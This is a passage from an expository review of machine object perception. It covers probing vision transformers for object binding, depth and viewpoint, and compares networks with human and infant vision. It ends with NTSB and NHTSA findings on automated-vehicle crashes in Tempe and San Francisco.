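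| ImageNet-trained | To predict labels | 84.2% | 0.42 |
| CLIP | To match pictures with captions | 82.9% | 0.38 |
| MAE | To fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.14 |

All five are vision transformers, so the differences probably come mostly from training. Training a network to match altered views of a picture rewards features that stay the same for an object when the framing changes, whereas a network trained to fill in hidden patches may need little more than each patch's surroundings.

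The signal could have been just the category, since two "dog" patches usually belong to one dog. To check, Li and colleagues trained another probe that assigned each patch to a category and then compared the categories, and it did worse than the pairwise probe. They also made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly separated the individual cars, but in later layers it grouped all the red cars together. Telling two identical cars apart may be of little use in the later layers of a network trained to recognise kinds of thing.

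They then disrupted the signal at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large by shuffling the part of each vector that the probe relied on among the patches of a picture, and trained new segmentation programs on the result. The average overlap with the correct outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Overlap with the correct areas for each category fell less, from 44.1% to 39.2%. When they instead gave every patch of an object the object's average for that part of the vector, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%. The shuffle also raised the network's error on its original training task from 0.618 to 0.675.

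This is better evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone. But the shuffled part may also have carried other information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only assumed a clean separation. They do not claim to have shown that object binding improves performance on later tasks.

### A signal that weakens with distance

Only 27.4% of the pairs came from the same object, so a probe could reach 90.2% accuracy by getting every "different" pair right and missing 36% of the "same" pairs. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) trained probes on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs and examined which pairs they missed.

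In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the average probability that the probe gave to two patches of one large object fell from 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart to 0.50 at distances of 22 or more. The curves for smaller objects were almost the same, so distance mattered more than size. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the results fitted

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

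with d measured in patches, λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore halves roughly every four patches (5.5 × ln 2 = 3.8). At long range the probability was below 0.5, so on average the probe leaned slightly towards calling two ends of the same object different things.

Singal points out that some decline is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, though its size varied, and in CLIP as well as the DINO models. MAE had hardly any signal to decline. The experiments do not identify the cause, which could be how the network handles position or the shapes of objects in the training photographs.

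The decline helps explain why the probe often fails to join patches of the same large object. It correctly joined 97.5% of pairs of patches within objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects covering 64 or more. However, it joined parts to wholes, such as a handle to its mug, as readily as it joined two patches of the whole.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same category, such as two cars, than two of different categories, such as a car and a tree. The gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances or objects of equal size. A simple measure of similarity between the patches' vectors showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so general resemblance accounts for less than half of the probe's gap.

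Occlusion made little difference once size was taken into account. Before that, partly hidden objects seemed to hold together better than fully visible ones by 8 to 10 points, because they tended to be larger and nearer the centre. Among objects of similar size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. This doesn't show that the networks see a rod as continuing behind a block, as Spelke's four-month-olds did when the rod moved, because an object counts as occluded even if something covers only one end and leaves the visible part in one piece. A closer comparison would use only objects whose visible part is split in two by something in front. In one such example from Li and colleagues, the probe correctly joined the separated parts of a deer.

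### Depth, surfaces and viewpoint

Probes for three-dimensional properties predict a quantity instead of a category. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) probed the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the slant of textured surfaces. R², the share of the variation in the true slant that the probe's predictions account for, was only 0.031 on the raw patch vectors but at least 0.992 after the first transformer layer. The slant was therefore available in the encoder, but the complete model still failed when it had to state it. Models did reasonably well after training on the task.

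An encoder from the MAE family reached an R² of 0.997 for surface slant, but the larger MAE that Li and colleagues tested had barely any object-binding signal. A network can apparently represent how a surface tilts without representing which patches belong to the same object. Spelke's results suggested that babies perceive surfaces before objects, and training a network to fill in hidden patches may teach it to represent only surfaces.

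Distance in metres is harder for general models to report. *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs* (2026) marked a point in a picture with an arrow and asked models how far away it was. An estimate usually counts as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. By this standard, GPT-5.5 was correct for 41% of points and Qwen3-VL-32B for 21%. Even some models with special training on depth did worse than a program that always gives the same distance. Adding a separate depth output let a model estimate the depth of every pixel and improved its answers to spatial questions. The developers trained this output, so its success does not prove that the original model already contained accurate distances.

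One way to test whether a network represents an object consistently across viewpoints is to mark a point in one picture and ask which of several points in another corresponds to it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) included this kind of matching among six visual tasks. Reading the answer directly from the vision encoder worked much better than asking the vision-language model built on it, which often did little better than guessing. But similar vectors for a mug's handle in two photographs don't establish that the encoder has anything like Marr's 3-D model of the mug, because the handle's texture or its role as a handle could also make them similar.

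Theodoridis and colleagues found weaker results for orientation. They used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed only in whether a pedestrian or bicycle faced left or right. They then probed small vision-language models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Averages over all image patches held almost no usable information about the pedestrian's direction. Averaging the left and right sides of the picture separately helped at 5 metres, especially for the larger bicycle. The bicycle probes did no better than guessing beyond 20 metres.

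### Between the encoder and the answer

Fu and colleagues tested whether the gap they found arose because later layers degraded the visual information. They trained probes at every layer and found about the same accuracy as in the vision encoder. They also tested whether the prompts were badly worded by training up to ten extra input vectors to act as a better prompt, which helped only a little. They then retrained the encoder, the translating network and the language model separately. Retraining the language model brought the largest improvement and also reduced its bias towards certain multiple-choice answers regardless of the picture.

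Results of this kind go back at least to *Vision language models are blind* (2024), in which probes on two encoders could tell whether two circles overlapped, although the full models often could not. But such comparisons favor the probe, because researchers train it on hundreds or thousands of examples of the question they then test, while the language model answers without that training. The retraining by Fu and colleagues is more informative than the original gap because it gives the model such training too.

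Theodoridis and colleagues located the losses more precisely by following four kinds of information from the first layer to the last. One was which of a truck's two indicator lights was on. In the vision encoder, a probe on the average of all patches did no better than guessing, because averaging removes the difference between left and right. For trucks at short distances, a′ then rose from about 0.1 to about 0.9 within one or two middle layers of the language model, which had computed the left-right relation from spatial information that the encoder had kept.

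Yet in InternVL3.5, one of the models, answers about the lights at 5 metres were close to chance, while a probe on the final layer was almost perfect. The probe used the same numbers that the model uses to choose its next word. Theodoridis and colleagues call this "cognitive failure", as opposed to "perceptual failure", where the probe fails too. Counting traffic barrels often produced the same pattern. For faraway objects, however, most of the loss had already occurred in the encoder.

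They also tested whether the models use the information the probes detect. While a model described a picture, they added the probe's weights w to its internal numbers or subtracted them. In their examples, a pedestrian vanished from one description, a single barrel became two, and a left indicator became a right one. They report that the rest of each description stayed accurate, but in the pedestrian example a stop sign also became a yield sign. The method had no such effect on orientation, which the probes had barely detected.

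Conflicts with prior knowledge, such as the three-legged ostrich, partly fit this pattern. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues more generally that vision-language models ignore visual detail in favour of things that have familiar names. This resembles the "verbalization bottleneck" that Chen and colleagues proposed for children's puzzles.

Lan and Walter (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that the vectors for different patches grow more alike in deeper layers, which they offer as a possible reason why details have so little effect. Probes could still succeed because they can learn to amplify small differences that the language model gives little weight. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the model's own deep layers to identify the relevant part of a picture and then masked the rest, which raised accuracy in several model families without retraining.

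Some apparent failures to use visible evidence depend on what counts as a good answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars. Without further instructions, the models gave a single answer in 96% to 100% of the COCO cases. Dai and colleagues describe these models as having correctly perceived all the candidates. But when the models were required to list the candidates first, the rate of single answers ranged from 10% to 85%. Prompting them to inspect, judge and then decide, with the objects marked in the picture, reduced the rate to about 9% to 12%. A person might also name the colour of the most prominent car, so the original answers are poor evidence that the models overlooked the others or could not use what they saw.

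Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can also make up for weak visual features. *Blinded by Language* reports that vision-language models were 10 to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognising objects but considerably better at counting and judging relations. It attributes part of the deficit to the free-text format, in which a model can lose marks for wording. Retraining the language model is therefore a promising remedy for some tasks, but the studies that looked inside models covered mostly small or openly available ones, so they do not show where the largest commercial models go wrong.

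### Binding errors in crowded scenes

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle. To tell them apart, a model has to represent which colour belongs to which shape. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) used this binding problem to explain failures in scenes with several objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) summarises their work and related studies as showing that models identify objects and their features noticeably less well when scenes are crowded or objects share features.

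This happens even though binding information can survive in the patch vectors, as the experiment with coloured shapes showed. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models keep track of objects with internal labels that depend on an object's position and not on its appearance. A model can then connect "red" and "square" because both carry the label for the same place. They traced binding errors, such as attaching a colour to the wrong object, directly to failures of these labels. The labels would also explain how a model without a built-in record for each object can still keep several apart.

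### Built-in object slots

Object-centric networks have a separate place for each object from the start. In the best-known design, Slot Attention, from 2020, a small number of vectors called slots compete for the features of the picture. If kᵢ is a vector computed from patch i and qⱼ one computed from slot j, the patch assigns slot j the weight

αᵢⱼ = e^(kᵢ·qⱼ) / Σₗ e^(kᵢ·qₗ).

The weights of each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches' features, and the process repeats a few times. In the desk photograph, one slot might end up representing the mug and another the laptop. An ordinary transformer has no such competition, since two vectors can both put full weight on the same patch.

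According to Li and colleagues, slot models have produced robust object representations for artificial scenes and some real ones, and they let users generate or edit scenes object by object. They are harder to scale up and train because the slots are added to the transformer. The number of slots also limits how many objects the network can keep separate, and competition between slots does not alone determine whether a handle should have its own slot.

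DINOv2 learned to represent which patches belong together without built-in slots. Networks can also connect colours with shapes without them, at least in simple scenes. Li and colleagues suggest that better training objectives or small changes to ordinary transformers could strengthen what these networks already learn. This is plausible, but their experiments did not include a slot model trained on the same photographs, so they do not rule out a benefit from slots. Such a comparison would be most useful for large objects and neighbouring objects of the same kind, where Singal found the learned signal weakest.

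## Comparisons with human and infant vision

Researchers compare people's and networks' answers picture by picture, because a person and a network with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. If each recognises 80 of the same 100 blurred photographs, but the network fails on the animals and the person on the furniture, they probably rely on different features. Researchers also compare which things people and networks judge to be alike, and how babies and video models respond when a hidden object seems to vanish.

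### Errors on the same images

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured error consistency, which is the agreement between two observers on individual images beyond what their two accuracies predict. Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images on which they agree should be

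c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If they actually agree on a share c_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on about 68 of 100 pictures (c_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Each gets 20 pictures wrong, so κ depends on how many of those errors they share.

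| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures they agree on | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 |

A κ near zero is evidence against a shared strategy, but a high κ doesn't prove one, since two different strategies can fail on the same pictures.

On conflict images such as the cat with elephant skin, the average κ was 0.331 between two people but 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. It was no higher between a person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, at 0.066. The κ between the two networks was 0.711, so they resembled each other far more than either resembled a person.

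In a larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. On 12 of the sets, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five, which included the sketches and silhouettes, error consistency with people rose almost in step with accuracy.

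Networks of very different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. Shared training data seems to be the main reason, because two copies of one design trained on different images agreed less than two different designs trained on the same images. According to *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022), children aged four to nine make errors on the same noisy pictures as adults, while networks make errors on different ones.

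*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human answers from 2021, grouping the distortions by how much each one lowered human accuracy and leaving out those at which people were only guessing. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Vision transformers were less human-like than convolutional networks on mild distortions, though often more accurate. These models are several years old, so the results may not hold for the general models of late 2026. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds that newer multimodal models describe scenes about as well as the best human describers, but this is again a comparison of overall quality.

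The choice of pictures can also create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small crop or blur lowered recognition by 71 percentage points for people but only 14 for the algorithms tested, which seemed to show that people depend on features the algorithms did not use. When the cropping stopped at the point where a network failed instead, the drop was fairly large for the network and small for people.

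### Judging what is alike

People also know that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a sofa, even if the dog and the sofa are both brown. Psychologists study this knowledge by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applies the same task to networks by comparing the vectors they compute for the pictures. Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between the dog and the sofa, 0.4 between the dog and the fish, and 0.2 between the fish and the sofa. The dog and the sofa are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the fish, whereas most people would choose the sofa. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. Even a perfect model of the average person would match only about two-thirds of the choices in the standard collection, because people disagree.

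Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained networks to better match these human judgements in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). They first adjusted one network, the teacher, until it matched 61.7% of human choices that were not in its training data. The teacher then judged far more sets of three ImageNet pictures than people could have judged at reasonable cost, and other networks learned to reproduce its judgements.

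The largest improvement was on pictures from broadly different categories. The original networks matched the majority of people in 36% to 57% of these cases, and the retrained ones in 66% to 69%. People matched each other in 62%, but a network can exceed that figure because the majority's choice is more predictable than any one person's. An ordinary vision transformer had placed lizards close to plants with a similar colour, texture or background, but after retraining it placed them with other animals.

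Retraining also made the networks more robust. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the networks learned from only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. The way people organise categories therefore seems useful to a classifier. But it is a limited part of object perception, since a network can learn to group dogs with fish without learning to find the boundary between a particular dog and a sofa.

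A fixed set of vectors can't fully reproduce human similarity judgements. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that these judgements depend on context and on the order in which two things are compared. The distance between two vectors, however, is the same in both directions.

### Babies and hidden objects

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested whether five-month-olds expect a hidden object to go on existing. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, and the rising screen hid it. In one event the screen stopped where it would have met the box, and in the other it swung all the way down, as if the box had gone. The babies looked longer at the second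 event, although they had already lost interest in that movement. In 1987 Baillargeon reported similar results for babies of four and a half months and some of three and a half.

Psychologists call this method "violation of expectation". Longer looking shows that babies distinguish the two events, but the reason is debatable. Critics of the drawbridge experiment later suggested that babies may prefer to watch a screen that moves further. A good experiment therefore needs a control in which the same movement is physically possible.

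### The same method applied to video models

Researchers use a model's prediction error in place of the looking time they measure in infants. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video from visible ones. It predicts the vectors that an encoder computes for the hidden parts rather than their pixels. If the model has learned that objects persist, a video in which a ball goes behind a screen and doesn't reappear should produce a larger error than one in which it does.

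The first widely used test of this kind, IntPhys, contains simple animated scenes. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that the original baseline did no better than guessing when the impossible event happened out of sight. By 2025, V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) argues that V-JEPA's results challenge the idea that understanding intuitive physics requires innate knowledge.

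*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle, and the ball either changes course or goes straight on. The ball can go straight on only if the path is clear, so its movement alone doesn't show whether the scene is possible. The table gives accuracy on both tests, where guessing would score 50%.

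| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | | 96.4% |

The human figure comes from the majority vote of three people per video, and each model's figure is the best of several runs.

Later results on IntPhys 2 are only a little better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on several video models, including some video generators, and all scored between about 55% and 68%. On GRASP, another set of possible and impossible videos, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, 55.6% after further training on video, and 57.8% when that training also used measurements of physical quantities over time.

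Prediction error may also be a poor substitute for looking time. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or fell past it. Stopping is impossible only over the opening, but on average it produced the larger error in both cases. Using a single error cut-off to classify events as impossible gave the right answer 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% of the time on the platform. Testing only the opening would have suggested that V-JEPA 2 had learned about support, although its error mostly followed the ball's movement. Critics of the drawbridge experiment had similarly suspected that babies' looking time mostly followed the movement they saw.

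Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined the model's predictions for the hidden area. They animated a ball moving across a textured background, then hid the strip along its path. They tested whether the prediction for the strip was closer to the encoder's vectors for a scene in which the ball continued or for one in which it had vanished. In one version of V-JEPA 2, the prediction was closer to "continued" in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later, the largest gap tested. The model did better with a stationary ball, at 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last visible view would have given about 97%.

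The encoder could represent the ball well when it was visible, so the loss occurred in the part of the model that makes predictions. A weak trace of the ball remained there, and the same version kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds when Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its original training. Brief extra training on balls in closed boxes raised the share of scenes in which the model predicted the ball inside the box from 5% to 100%. It also raised the IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar training without boxes raised the score too. A high IntPhys score is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

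Models that generate video have related problems. Babies a few months old look longer when a box perched too far over an edge fails to fall. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models pairs of nearly identical pictures of such a box, one just before its tipping point and one just past it, and had them generate what happens next. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, showed the correct outcome for both pictures in 18.3% of pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. A model can score below chance because always showing the same outcome gets every pair wrong, and unclear videos count as errors.

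When the prompt stated the outcome, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the models could often draw the right event but had not determined which one would occur. The pictures did contain the necessary information, since Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words, changed its answer for 61% of the steps that crossed the tipping point but only 15% of equally large steps that did not.

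Even a video model with human-level accuracy may reach its answers differently from people. In the Physion test, viewers see the start of an animation and predict whether two objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, trained classifiers on V-JEPA 2's encoder to make the same predictions. The classifiers were right 73.2% of the time, against 74.2% for people. However, their majority answer differed from people's on 26.4% of the clips, whereas two halves of the human group differed on 4.8%. Agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.48 between the classifiers and people, and 0.91 between the two human halves. Both values are higher than they would be for individuals, because a majority vote hides one person's lapses.

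The classifiers beat people by 11.8 percentage points on scenes with linked objects but were 10.5 points worse on dominoes, where the outcome depends on a chain of events that has not happened yet. This fits the idea that the model relies more on the visible layout than on predicting what will happen, though Li and colleagues found only correlational evidence for it.

### What a child sees

A five-month-old who has been awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours of visual experience. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, several hundred times as much. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. A person viewing one image per second for 12 hours a day would need about 25 years to see them all.

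The content differs as well as the amount. A baby sees the same few rooms, people and toys over and over, from continuously changing angles, and increasingly chooses where to look and what to pick up. Researchers have fitted children with head cameras to study the effect of such experience. The best-known collection, SAYCam, has about 400 hours of video from three children. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses 194 hours from one of them, recorded when the child was 6 to 30 months old. These recordings amount to about two hours a week, or roughly 2% of the child's waking hours in that period.

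Models can learn some object names from little data. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an earlier model that learned to connect words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings, though it remains in doubt how robust and general this learning was. The child's point of view seems to help. In *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020), models trained on 200 moments when somebody named an object reached 16.1% accuracy with the infants' view and 8.3% with the parents' view of the same kind of play. With more examples, the models trained on infants' views kept improving, while those trained on parents' views levelled off. One likely reason is that a toy in a baby's hands fills much of the baby's view.

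Knowing an object's name is different from expecting the object to persist when hidden. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching may not be enough to learn that expectation. The comparison with V-JEPA 2 gives this some support, since babies seem to have the expectation after seeing a tiny fraction as much as the model saw in its training video. The comparison doesn't show what else is needed. Babies also touch and move things, and evolution may have given them a head start. V-JEPA's 98.3% on IntPhys once looked like good evidence that a head start is unnecessary, but later experiments have weakened that evidence considerably.

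### Does predicting brain activity show a shared mechanism?

Neuroscientists often describe neural networks as the best available models of human vision, partly because the networks predict brain activity well. To measure how well, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey. They fit a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to the response of each neuron or small brain area, then check how well that sum predicts responses to new pictures.

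*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argued that good prediction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a network may predict the brain's response from features that the brain does not use. Suppose, in the invented example of mugs and bowls, that a neuron responds only to handles, with response h = +1 for a mug and −1 for a bowl. A network represents only the surface, with b = +2 for a desk and −2 for a cloth. If mugs are always on desks and bowls are always on cloths, b/2 predicts the neuron's response perfectly, even on new pictures. But for a mug on a cloth, the neuron's response is +1 and the prediction is −1. Shape, texture and background are usually correlated in ordinary photographs too.

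CORnet-S had a leading score on Brain-Score, a public set of tests that compare networks with brain and behavioural data, but its errors were no more like people's than ResNet-50's were.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in 2023 with many replies. Some defenders of Brain-Score objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model, and proposed adding more psychological experiments to the public tests. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended general networks because these let researchers study many abilities together instead of one phenomenon at a time. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accepted that networks often fail to reproduce known facts about perception. They proposed keeping deep learning but using tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions.

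Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that networks fail many psychological tests but pointed out that such limits are often overcome, as the bias towards texture had been in some models. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) argued, by contrast, that networks were becoming worse models of biological vision as they became larger and more accurate.

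These replies are mostly about how to build and test better models, and they don't refute the narrower argument about prediction. Wichmann and colleagues are right that a failure in one generation of networks is little evidence about the next. But a higher score on ordinary photographs would not show that a new network sees as people do, because the handle and the desk usually appear together in such photographs.

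## Crash investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

After a crash, investigators can sometimes recover what a car's software computed moment by moment. Two US agencies produce most of the public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. Their documents show that some failures occurred because the cameras could not see enough. In other cases, the software detected the object but predicted its movement wrongly or chose the wrong action. In one case, a person gave the car a wrong answer.

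### From sensor to action

An automated driving system does all of the driving under stated conditions. To sense their surroundings, many vehicles carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. Radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out laser light, and both time the echo. If the echo takes t seconds, the object is at a distance of ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a lidar echo from 100 metres away arrives after about 0.67 millionths of a second.

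Detection picks out separate objects from these measurements. Classification gives each object a label, such as "pedestrian", and tracking links it to detections from earlier moments. Prediction uses the label and past movement to estimate where the object will go next, and planning sets the steering and braking. Some systems also depend on help from a person in the driver's seat or from a remote worker who responds to queries from the software.

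A bystander who sees a car hit a cyclist can't tell, for example, whether low sun washed out the camera's image or the software detected the cyclist but predicted a turn the cyclist didn't make. A better camera would help only in the first case.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, had one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, although the four cameras for close range were not in use. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the recorded data.

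| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
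| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors and the detector worked, and radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and estimated her speed. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each wrong label led to a wrong prediction of her movement. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Neither rule accounted for a person walking across the road.

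The NTSB said the software did not label her a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and Uber had not designed the system to consider jaywalkers. Her location seems to have influenced how the software classified her, much as the beach influenced how the cow was classified in the photographs that Beery and colleagues tested. The NTSB did not explain how the location affected the classification.

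The wrong names would have mattered less if the software had used her earlier positions. To estimate a velocity from positions, a program needs at least two sightings that it treats as the same thing:

velocity = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

Suppose a person is 8 metres to the left of the car's lane and one second later is 6.6 metres from it. The person is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the lane in under five seconds. This calculation is the same whether the label is "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". Uber's software could not make it after a change of label, because it then stopped using the object's tracking history to predict its path. With only one position left, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software combined that history with the assumption about traffic lanes and predicted that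 she would move along the road.

This was therefore a failure of object persistence as well as of naming. A person who takes a shape in the dark first for a car and then for a bicycle still sees one thing moving to the right, as the idea of an object file implies. Each time the classification changed, Uber's prediction software in effect started again with a new object and did not use the positions already recorded. According to the NTSB's final account, the system continued to track the pedestrian until the crash, so the failure occurred between tracking and prediction.

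### Braking, and the cause the board named

Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within these limits. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the label had just changed to "bicycle", the car was about 48 metres away, so a correct prediction then would have been just in time for it to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was about 22 metres away, and it would have needed 26 metres to stop even if braking had reached its limit instantly.

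That was when the software first recognised an emergency, but it held back its planned braking for a second while it checked whether the danger was real, or until the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it was to sound a warning and slow down gently. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

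In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

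The probable cause leaves out the software because the board was explaining why nothing stopped a foreseeable error from killing someone. Everyone involved expected the test vehicle to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had also removed another safeguard, since Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The board's explanation is compatible with an account of why the error occurred, which is what researchers studying machine perception would look for.

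Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, dropped action suppression, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. Uber reported that, in a simulation using the sensor data from the crash, the new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because the new version also labelled her correctly, the simulation does not show whether keeping her past positions would have been enough on its own.

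### San Francisco, October 2023

In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then, based on what its software registered after the impact, it pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car was designed to move out of traffic after a side impact, but in this crash it should have stayed where it was. The woman's feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

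The software therefore failed to connect the pedestrian in front of the car, the impact, and the pair of legs beside the wheel. An ordinary detector would not connect them either, because it processes each image separately. Most people would connect them at once, and even a driver who had seen nothing would have felt the bump and had reason to get out and look.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system despite its name, because the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when camera visibility has become too poor and alert the driver.

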